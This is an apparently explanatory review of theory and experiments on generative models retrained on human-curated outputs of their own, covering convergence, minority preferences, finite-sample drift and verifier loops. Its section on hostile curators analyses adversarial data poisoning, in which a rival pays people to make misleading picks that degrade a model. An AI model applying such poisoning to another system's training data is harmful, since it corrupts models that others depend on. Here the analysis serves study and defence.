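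The loop can also eliminate a compromise that would suit everyone better. If c = 2.2, C has a reward of 0.79 for both groups, whereas an even mixture of A and B gives each group an average reward of 0.69. C still disappears because the loop maximises averages of e^r, which give extra weight to high rewards.

### With few candidates, the majority wins

These results assume an unlimited pool, and they change completely when K = 2. In the example with only A and B, both groups are equally reliable at picking their favourite from a mixed pair, so the larger group's favourite is chosen more often. That favourite takes over, even if the larger group judges only 51% of the pairs. If the groups are the same size, the shares of A and B never change.

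For general K, the condition for a rare output A to grow is

q × 4K/(K + 3) + (1 − q) × K/(4K − 3) > 1

If A fails this condition, it vanishes from any starting share below 100%. The left-hand side of the condition is W when A is rare. W is a convex function of A's share and equals one when A is the only output, so if W is at or below one when A is rare, it can't rise above one at any larger share. The table shows the share of contests a group must exceed for its favourite to survive.

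| Candidates per contest | e^r of 4 against 1 | Arbitrarily strong preferences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| K = 2 | 50% | 50% |
| K = 4 | 35% | 25% |
| K = 10 | 26% | 10% |
| Unlimited K | 20% | 0% |

Members of a group can't pick an output that isn't among the candidates, however strongly they feel. With four pictures per prompt, as on Midjourney, a taste that fewer than a quarter of users share would disappear in this example. Falahati and colleagues tested pool sizes from 16 to 1,024 and found little difference above 256, but they didn't test the small pools that people usually choose from.

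A small K also favours compromises. With K = 2 and equal groups, C wins if c is above 2, that is, when C's reward exceeds the average reward of A and B.

With K = 2, the loop may not converge at all. Suppose three equal groups rank three outputs A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for first, second and third place. Averaged over the groups, A beats B 52.7% of the time, and B beats C and C beats A equally often. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. Unless the model starts out producing all three outputs equally often, the product of their shares falls every round, and the model cycles among them in ever wider swings. With unlimited K, the same groups would lead the model to produce each output a third of the time.

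### Experiments with several rewards

Falahati and colleagues first tested the loop on points in a plane. Each of two equal groups had a favourite point and a reward that fell with the squared distance from that point. The model was a single bell curve for ten rounds and a mixture of two after that, so it could show at most two clusters. Both clusters survived when the favourite points were far apart, but they merged near the middle when the points were closer than about 2 units.

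Cover's objective predicts such a transition. For two equal groups with mirrored rewards, the limit lies at the highest points of e^r₁ + e^r₂. Here that sum is two bell curves added together, and it has two separate peaks only if their centres are more than √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. Just above that distance, the peaks are barely higher than the middle, so selection takes many rounds to favour them over it. That may explain part of the difference between 1.41 and the observed distance of 2.

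On CIFAR-10, they used the same image generator and classifier as Ferbach and colleagues' single-reward experiments, but with one to five target classes. Each reward favoured one class and determined an equal share of the picks. The table shows the class entropy after retraining, which is 0 if all images belong to one class and 2.30 if all ten classes are equally common. The theory implies that only the target classes survive, in equal shares, and the last column shows the entropy that would result.

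| Number of rewards | Measured class entropy | Entropy with only the target classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 1.67 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 1.69 | 1.61 |

More rewards preserved more variety. They also improved image quality, lowering the Fréchet inception distance from 100 with one reward to 36 with five. But the measured entropy with two or more rewards is higher than the target classes alone could produce, so other classes must still have been present after the 25 rounds. Part of the measured diversity therefore remained because the loop hadn't finished converging.

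The runs with two unequal groups fit the theory less well. At a 40:60 split the entropy was 0.79, but at 30:70 it was only 0.04, which means over 99% of the images belonged to one class. With well-separated rewards and unlimited K, a 30% group should have kept close to 30% of the outputs, for an entropy of 0.61. A small K or training errors could explain why the minority nearly disappeared.

The text experiment used a small GPT-2-style model and two target lengths. The reward was minus the number of words by which a text missed the target. Over 20 rounds, the entropy of the text lengths stayed higher when the targets were further apart. Falahati and colleagues conclude that the model spreads its outputs between the targets instead of converging to one compromise length.

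The theory also predicts that texts won't settle at a compromise length under this reward. Between the targets, e^r₁ + e^r₂ is a convex function of length, so it is highest at the targets. But in the theoretical limit, half the texts are at each target, and the entropy is 0.69 however far apart the targets are. The effect of distance on entropy therefore probably comes from intermediate lengths that selection hadn't yet removed. Entropy also can't distinguish two separate peaks from one broad one.

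Another experiment was closer to how developers train assistants. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on its own answers for 30 rounds, with two other models scoring the answers for helpfulness and safety. Selecting answers for only one of these qualities made them worse on the other. Using each score for half of the picks kept the answers competitive on both. It also kept the wording more varied, with about 60% of two-word sequences distinct, compared with 47% to 49% under a single score.

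### Hostile curators

Some groups may want to damage the model. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a rival company that pays people to make misleading choices. Let h be the hostile curators' share of the contests, let u = e^r for the genuine users, and let v be the corresponding quantity for the hostile ones. With unlimited K, the update implies that one round changes the genuine users' average u by

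(1 − h) Var(u)/E[u] + h Cov(u, v)/E[v]

The genuine picks always push the average up. The hostile picks push it down only if u and v have a negative covariance, meaning that the hostile curators tend to favour what genuine users dislike. Wei and Zhang prove bounds with the same two terms for finite K. (Their lower bound overstates the gain when the covariance is positive, because it divides by the smallest value of v.)

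If the covariance is positive, the average reward keeps rising, but it can level off below its maximum, contrary to their conclusion that it still converges to the maximum. Suppose three outputs have u = 11, 10 and 9 and v = 1, 100 and 90, half the curators are hostile, and the outputs start with probabilities of 1%, 50% and 49%. The covariance is positive in every round, yet the model converges to the second output. This happens because the hostile curators agree with the users about most outputs and suppress only the best one, which is too rare to affect the covariance much.

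A negative covariance isn't always harmful either. In the example with A and B, genuine users might prefer A and hostile curators B, again with e^r of 4 against 1. The covariance is then negative throughout, but a hostile share of up to 20% doesn't affect the limit, and a 30% share leaves A with 83% of the outputs. With K = 2, any hostile minority eventually loses completely. The same effect eliminates sincere minorities, since the update depends only on what people choose, not why.

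Wei and Zhang also find that real data alone isn't a sufficient defence. When the covariance is negative, their bound with reference data no longer guarantees an improvement over the real data. This doesn't prove that harm occurs, but the example shows that it can. Suppose 60% of the curators are hostile and the reference data contain A and B equally often. With unlimited K, A falls to 33% of the outputs without reference data. When half the training data are reference data, A settles at 46%, which is much better but still below the 50% from training on reference data alone.

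### An owner and a public

Curators can also act one after the other. In Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, a model's owner first selects outputs to train on, and the public then selects from what the new model produces. The public's picks go into the dataset for later rounds. Both follow Luce's rule, with different rewards. The paper describes three outcomes:

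- If the owner and the public have the same best outputs, the model converges to those.
- If their best outputs only partly overlap, just the shared ones survive.
- If there is no overlap, the owner's best outputs survive, and among these only the ones the public likes most.

The paper's equations don't imply the last outcome, which would give the owner most of the power. In those equations, the next model depends only on the owner's picks, so the public has no influence. If the owner instead selects from the public's picks, then with unlimited K a full cycle multiplies each output's probability by e^(r_O + r_P), apart from rescaling, where r_O and r_P are the two rewards. The loop then maximises the sum of the rewards, and it doesn't matter who goes first. The result matches the paper's when the two sides share some best outputs. When they don't, a compromise can have a higher total reward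 than either side's favourite. In the example with A, B and C, that happens if c is above 2.

The experiments are inconclusive. In one, GPT-2 models generated short texts for an owner and a public who preferred different lengths, and the texts settled at around four words. The public wanted five or six. The paper gives the owner's range as three to four words in one place, which would make the result a win for the owner, and as one to three in another, which would make it a compromise outside both ranges.

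The paper's central result is an impossibility theorem. If the two sides' best outputs differ, curation can't have all of these properties:

- Full coverage: outputs that are best for only one side keep a positive share, for both sides.
- Symmetric influence: swapping the two rewards leaves the final model unchanged.
- Independence from the start: every first model that can produce all outputs leads to the same final model.

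In the version where the rewards are added, full coverage requires at least two outputs to tie for the highest sum. But curation preserves the proportions of tied outputs, so the final model depends on the initial model.

Falahati and colleagues state the theorem too broadly, for any repeated curation based on the Bradley-Terry model. When the two groups share the contests equally instead of taking turns, and there are at least three candidates, the loop with A and B converges to half of each from any mixed start and has all three properties. The obstacle is therefore the two-stage procedure, and assigning each contest to a randomly chosen group can avoid it.

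They also conclude that neither side can gain by misrepresenting its preferences. That conclusion depends on the disputed third outcome, in which the result depends only on which outputs are best. If the rewards are added together, a side can gain by exaggerating. For example, with c = 2.2 the loop converges to C, but if an owner acts as if A had an e^r of 16 instead of 4, it converges to A.

### Models that learn from each other

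Finally, several models, each with its own users, may train on one another's outputs. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* analyses two such models. Each trains on real data, unfiltered synthetic data and curated picks, and some of the synthetic data and picks come from the other model. Wei and colleagues cite the paper as finding that even well-meant curation can lower the reward.

The analysis tracks the models' parameters instead of assuming that the models can represent any distribution. If the training loss is smooth and strongly convex, and both models use enough real data, the pair converges to a single stable point. The paper then examines how a model's average reward at this point changes when the share of curated data in its training set rises slightly.

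The extra data push the model's parameters in some direction. The other model reacts, and its new outputs push back. A matrix S describes the combined effect, and the reward changes in proportion to

(direction that raises the reward) · S (push from the curated data)

Without the interaction, a push towards higher reward raises the reward in the single-model case that the paper considers, but when the interaction is present, S can reverse the push. The paper proves that curation still helps if the push is aligned with the reward closely enough to outweigh the distortion from S.

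In the paper's example, a text model writes captions and an image model draws from them. Each model has two parameters. Curation pushes the text model by (1, −1), which appears to increase the reward because only the first parameter affects it. At the stable point, however, the reward falls by half a unit for every unit of curation.

The models would never reach that point, because the feedback matrix in the example has an eigenvalue of −1.64 and any deviation grows with each cycle. But if we replace the image model's matrix with one whose rows are (−0.2, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.7), the loop converges, and each unit of curation still lowers the reward by 1.8 units. Curation reduces the second parameter, the image model amplifies that reduction, and the feedback pulls the first parameter down by more than curation raised it.

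In a larger simulation with 24 parameters per model, curating one model more strongly raised that model's reward at both coupling strengths the paper examined closely. The other model's reward rose when the coupling was weak and fell when it was strong.

The paper also reports an experiment with two image generators on CIFAR-10. One model's users preferred warm colours and the other's preferred cool ones. Each round used 8,000 images, half real and half curated. Adding 2,000 curated images to the warm model's training set raised its final reward when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool model, but lowered it in a setting where that share was higher.

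This shows that curation can backfire in trained models, but the cause may be simpler than the feedback in the two-parameter example. Many of the added images came from the cool model and reflected the opposite taste, so they acted like a hostile group's picks. The added images also reduced the share of real data from 50% to 40%.

In a final test, two small language models trained only on data from each other's domain. One model summarised long articles and the other paraphrased short texts. Their rewards on their own tasks hardly changed, but each improved on the other's usual kind of input. Interaction can therefore change a model considerably with little effect on the score its developers track.

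## Do the proofs survive finite samples and limited models?

The convergence theorem assumes that each round yields unlimited picks and that the model can fit any distribution. With finitely many picks, a loop can lose the best outputs by chance, and if the model can't fit every distribution, the loop can converge to a different limit from the theorem's.

### A finite number of picks

Suppose each round yields N picks, and the next model reproduces them exactly, so that an output's new probability is its share of the picks. Each pick is x with probability p(x)H(x), so the number of copies of x follows a binomial distribution. Population geneticists call this the Wright-Fisher model with selection, in which each of N offspring gets a randomly drawn parent, and fitter parents are more likely to be drawn.

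On average, the next model is still pH, as in the theorem. But an output with no copies never returns, and the chance of that is

(1 − p(x)H(x))^N ≈ e^(−N p(x) H(x))

For example, with N = 2,500 picks, an output that starts with probability 1 in 10,000 and has no selective advantage (H = 1) has a 78% chance of disappearing in the first round.

A maximiser does have an advantage, but it can still disappear early. While an output is rare, each copy leaves a roughly Poisson-distributed number of copies in the next round, with mean H. Let s be the chance that the line descending from one copy never dies out. The line dies out only if the lines of all its offspring do, so

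1 − s = e^(−Hs)

and the output as a whole survives with probability 1 − e^(−N p₀(x) H s). The table gives the results for a maximiser that starts at 1 in 10,000 and has a reward 1 above everything else, with N = 2,500.

| Candidates per contest | H while rare | Disappears in round 1 | Survives in the long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K = 2 | 1.46 | 69% | 18% |
| K = 4 | 1.90 | 62% | 31% |
| Unlimited K | 2.72 | 51% | 46% |

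The population theorem predicts that this output takes over in every case. For a 99% chance of survival with K = 4, the loop would need about 32,000 picks per round. Smaller advantages make survival even less likely, because s is roughly 2(H − 1) when H is close to one. With unlimited K, a single copy of an output whose reward is 0.01 above the rest has about a 2% chance of starting a line that survives.

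### Drift among equals

The theorem says that equally rewarded outputs keep their relative probabilities. With finite N, they drift. Let D be the chance that two independent outputs of the model differ. Two outputs of the next model copy the same pick with probability 1/N, and otherwise copy two independent draws from the current model. If all rewards are equal, D therefore shrinks on average by a factor of exactly

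1 − 1/N

per round. With N = 2,500, halving D takes about 1,700 rounds.

Many rare outputs can disappear while D barely falls. Suppose the model produces a thousand equally good pictures equally often. Each has 2.5 copies on average in the first round, so about 82 disappear in that round. After 20 rounds only about 200 remain, although D has fallen by less than 1%.

Chance eventually leaves only one picture, as in an uncurated loop, so the theorem's limit describes the average over many runs of the loop, not the outcome of any single run.

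Drift can also defeat small reward differences. Suppose two outputs start out equally common and one has a reward higher by a small gap g. A standard approximation from population genetics gives the better one's chance of taking over as

1 / (1 + e^(−Ng))

for unlimited K, with Ng/2 in place of Ng for K = 2. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the reward gap multiplied by N. For N = 2,500 and g = 0.001, the better output wins 92% of the time with unlimited K and 78% with K = 2. Reward differences far below 1/N hardly matter, and neither do reward errors that small, even though Zhao and colleagues proved that arbitrarily small errors can change the population limit completely.

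### Models that generalise

Real networks can generate outputs that aren't in their training data. For example, a network trained on pictures of cats can draw new ones. An output can therefore return after it has disappeared from the curated samples, which corresponds to mutation in the Wright-Fisher model.

Suppose a fraction μ of the model's outputs are new and exactly as good as the old ones. Two outputs match only if neither is new and they copy either the same pick or two matching picks. The chance of a match, F = 1 − D, therefore settles where

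F = (1 − μ)² ( 1/N + (1 − 1/N) F )

which gives F ≈ 1/(1 + 2Nμ) for small μ. With N = 2,500 and one new output in a thousand, D settles at about 83% instead of falling to zero.

New outputs can also be mistakes. Suppose that after each round of curation, training errors turn a fraction μ of the good outputs into defective ones whose reward is lower by g. With unlimited K and unlimited data, the defective share settles at

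μ / (1 − e^(−g))

For μ = 1% and g = 1, that is 1.6%, so the average reward stays slightly below the maximum. If μ exceeds 1 − e^(−g), errors arise faster than selection removes them, and the good outputs disappear. For example, a 1% error rate eliminates good outputs whose reward advantage is 0.01.

Generalisation could also help if the network combines features of good picks into an output better than any of them. The theorem's ceiling, the best output of the first model, would then be a poor guide to what the loop can reach in practice.

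### What a limited model can still guarantee

Now suppose the data are unlimited but the model belongs to a restricted class, such as bell curves or networks of a fixed size. One part of the theorem survives, because the lower bound from the expectation-maximisation argument holds for restricted models too. With unlimited K, and with qₜ again the distribution of the picks, it becomes, for any model p,

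log E_p[e^r] ≥ log Eₜ[e^r] + E_qₜ[ log( p(x) / pₜ(x) ) ]

The last term is how much better p fits the picks than the current model does. So if the new model fits the picks at least as well as the current one, the average of e^r can't fall, even if training doesn't find the exact maximum of the likelihood.

For finite K, the same argument with H in place of e^r shows that H, still computed against rivals from the old model, averages at least one under the new model. For K = 2, this means the new model's outputs beat the old model's at least half the time. This is weaker than a rising average reward, because a model that beats its predecessor at least half the time may not beat earlier models that often.

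Steady improvement doesn't guarantee that the loop reaches the maximum. For example, a model may be limited to a single bell curve, while a curator with unlimited candidates accepts only numbers within 0.1 of −1 or +1. If the curve is centred on 0, the curator picks equally from both sides, and the best-fitting curve has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. The next round gives the same result, so the share of acceptable outputs never rises above about 10%, whereas a fully flexible model would reach 100% after one round.

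This balance is unstable. If slightly more picks fall on one side, the curve shifts that way, the imbalance grows, and the loop ends at a single peak. The reward then reaches its maximum, but the model has lost half of the maximisers that it should keep under the theorem.

### Stability theorems for uncurated loops

The best-known theorems about retraining models of limited flexibility concern data that nobody has curated. Bertrand and colleagues describe the model by a vector of parameters θ. Let θ* be the best fit to the real data, and let ε be the distance between that best model and the data (the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other). Two constants describe the likelihood near θ*: c is a lower bound on how sharply it peaks, and L limits how much its curvature varies from one output to another. Each round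 uses λ synthetic samples per real one. If

λ (1 + Lε/c) < 1/2

and the loop starts close enough to θ*, then its parameters converge to θ* at a geometric rate. The condition requires more than two thirds real data, even if the model class fits the data perfectly.

Ferbach and colleagues relaxed this condition to Lε < c and λ < c/(2Lε), so any nonzero share of real data is enough if the model class fits perfectly. For Lε/c = 0.1, the required share of real data falls from 69% to 17%.

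Bertrand and colleagues also show that with a finite number of samples, n, the parameters stay near θ* with high probability. The bound on their distance from θ* shrinks roughly like 1/√n, apart from a term for imperfect optimisation. The result assumes that training on n samples gives nearly the same parameters as training on unlimited data, which they acknowledge is a fairly strong assumption.

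Neither theorem carries over to curated data. Without curation, the best model θ* is a fixed point, because it is the best fit both to the real data and to its own outputs. Curation changes the distribution of those outputs before training, so this no longer holds. Ferbach and colleagues therefore return to fully flexible models when they add a curator. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* analyzes two parametric models with curation. It proves that the process converges when there is enough real data, but not that it converges to the highest reward.

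### A verifier in linear regression

More is known about a simpler kind of curator, a verifier that accepts or rejects each output without comparing it to others. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies linear regression, where the model predicts a number y from inputs x using a vector of coefficients. The model generates values of y with random noise, a verifier accepts those close enough to its own prediction, and the next coefficients are the best fit to the accepted values. The verifier's prediction uses coefficients θ_c, which may differ from the true ones.

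The model provably converges to θ_c if the number of accepted samples per round grows without limit, so it inherits any bias the verifier has.

In the one-dimensional case, suppose the model is a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the verifier accepts values between 0 and 2. If the true mean is 0.6 and the first estimate is 0, then with unlimited samples the next estimates are 0.72, 0.92 and 0.98, and the limit is 1. The error falls from 0.6 to 0.12 in the first round, then rises toward 0.4. Each round shrinks the gap between any two estimates by a factor that depends on the variance of the accepted values. Cutting off the tails of a bell curve always lowers its variance, so this factor is below one.

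The limit differs from the population theorem's. A fully flexible model would reach the original distribution restricted to the interval from 0 to 2 after one round and stay there. The bell curve can't match that distribution because its width is fixed. It moves instead to the middle of the interval, where 68% of its outputs are acceptable, the highest rate possible at any position. This agrees with the likelihood argument above, if acceptance counts as the reward.

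The difference is even greater when the verifier accepts everything above some threshold. All acceptable values are then equally good, and a flexible model would stop moving after one round. Yi and colleagues prove that the bell curve's mean is unbounded, since moving further up always makes a few more outputs acceptable. (For a lower threshold, their theorem has minus infinity where it should have plus infinity.)

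Verification can still help in the short run. If the verifier is unbiased and accepts values within one standard deviation of the truth, a single round with plenty of synthetic data cuts the mean squared error by about 92%. A biased verifier helps only if the reduction in random error outweighs the added bias. The experiments also show early gains that level off, including one that repeatedly trained a small language model on the best eighth of its own news summaries. The proof relies on synthetic inputs that lie along fixed perpendicular directions, a convenient design that splits the regression into separate one-dimensional problems.

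Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, remove that restriction by drawing the inputs at random, and keep the number of generated samples, m, fixed. But their verifier is exact. It accepts a generated value if it lies within δ of the true prediction. If δ is small compared with the noise σ that the model adds to its outputs, the starting error is no larger than σ, and m is large enough, then after T rounds the expected squared error is at most

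( 2(δ/σ)⁴/9 )^T × (initial squared error) + a constant × dδσ/m

where d is the number of coefficients. The initial error therefore disappears geometrically, but a fixed sample size leaves a floor. About mδ/σ samples pass the check, each with an error of at most δ, and estimating d coefficients from them gives a squared error of order dδσ/m.

In a single round, if the noise is smaller than both the threshold and the model's own errors, verification mostly selects questions that the model already answers well, and the leading term of the error doesn't improve. The curated loop has the same limitation because its gain depends on how much the rewards vary. Updating only some of the coefficients does not correct errors in the frozen ones, and a stricter verifier can then increase the total error by leaving too few samples.

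Both regression results support the idea that repeated selection transfers the curator's standards even to limited models. They don't support the prediction that variety disappears, because the noise level is fixed externally and the model never learns to reduce it.

### How many samples does selection need?

The population theorem requires only that the best outputs have positive probability. With finite samples, the size of that probability also matters. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* for a language model that acts as its own curator. The reward for an answer is its log probability under the original model, so the best answer to a prompt is the one that model makes most likely. They call training towards such answers sharpening.

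Their central quantity is the coverage coefficient:

C = the average over prompts of 1 / (original model's probability of the best answer)

If the best answer always has probability 1%, C is 100. If it has probability 50% on half of the prompts and 0.1% on the other half, C is 501, so a few hard prompts can dominate the average.

Their method draws several answers per prompt, keeps the most likely one, and fits a new model to the results by maximum likelihood. To make the new model give the best answer at least 1 − δ of the time on all but a fraction ε of prompts, it needs at most about

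C × log|Π| × log(1/δ) / (δε²)

sampled answers, where |Π| is the number of models in the class. A lower bound shows that, for some model classes, no method that only samples from the original model and reads off the probabilities can do much better. In particular, the dependence on C is unavoidable.

This supports the population result with finite data and a limited model class, but only for one round, and the class must contain a model that exactly reproduces the best-of-N answers. The reward is also unusually favourable, because the best answer is by definition the most probable one, while a human curator's favourite could be far rarer. Huang and colleagues also analyse a reinforcement learning method designed to explore unlikely answers, which can avoid the dependence on C for some model classes. The curated loop only samples from the current model, so it has no such mechanism.

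If the first model never gives a correct answer, correct answers must come from elsewhere. In *Escaping Collapse*, Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025) analyse a loop that draws k answers to each prompt and adds a correct one to the training data if it finds any. It sends the prompts it failed on to an outside source, which may be a person, and adds the source's answers unchecked. The source can be poor, as long as at least a fraction β of its answers are correct, whichever prompts it receives.

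They prove that this loop converges to a model that answers nearly every prompt correctly. Suppose there are 7,000 prompts, only 10% of the outside answers are correct, and the target is 95% correct. If the outside answers have a small enough weight, 58 rounds with 170 answers per prompt reach this target with a probability of at least 98%. Unlike the population theorem, this theorem allows a finite number of samples, but it still assumes that the model fits its training data exactly, however little weight an answer has. It also assumes a perfect check of correctness.

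Amin and colleagues also show that the outside answers are necessary in the worst case. If the first model gets every prompt wrong and no correct answers come from outside, there are no correct answers to select. This is the finite-sample counterpart of the fact that curation never adds outputs.

Their experiments used Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, on 374 Python problems. The table shows how often the model solved these training problems after five rounds.

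| Training | Solved in one try | Solved at least once in 32 tries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 22.7% | 69.8% |
| Correct answers only | 62.6% | 69.0% |
| Correct answers plus outside answers | 69.0% | 84.0% |

Selection alone nearly tripled the model's success rate on a single try, but given 32 tries, it solved no more problems than before. It became more reliable at giving answers it could already find.

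The "outside" answers in this experiment came from the original model, which was given a fixed number of extra attempts at the problems the current model had failed. The original model could solve many of these problems, but too rarely for a correct answer to appear in 32 samples. Under the population theorem, selection can amplify these answers, but the actual loop needed extra sampling to find them.
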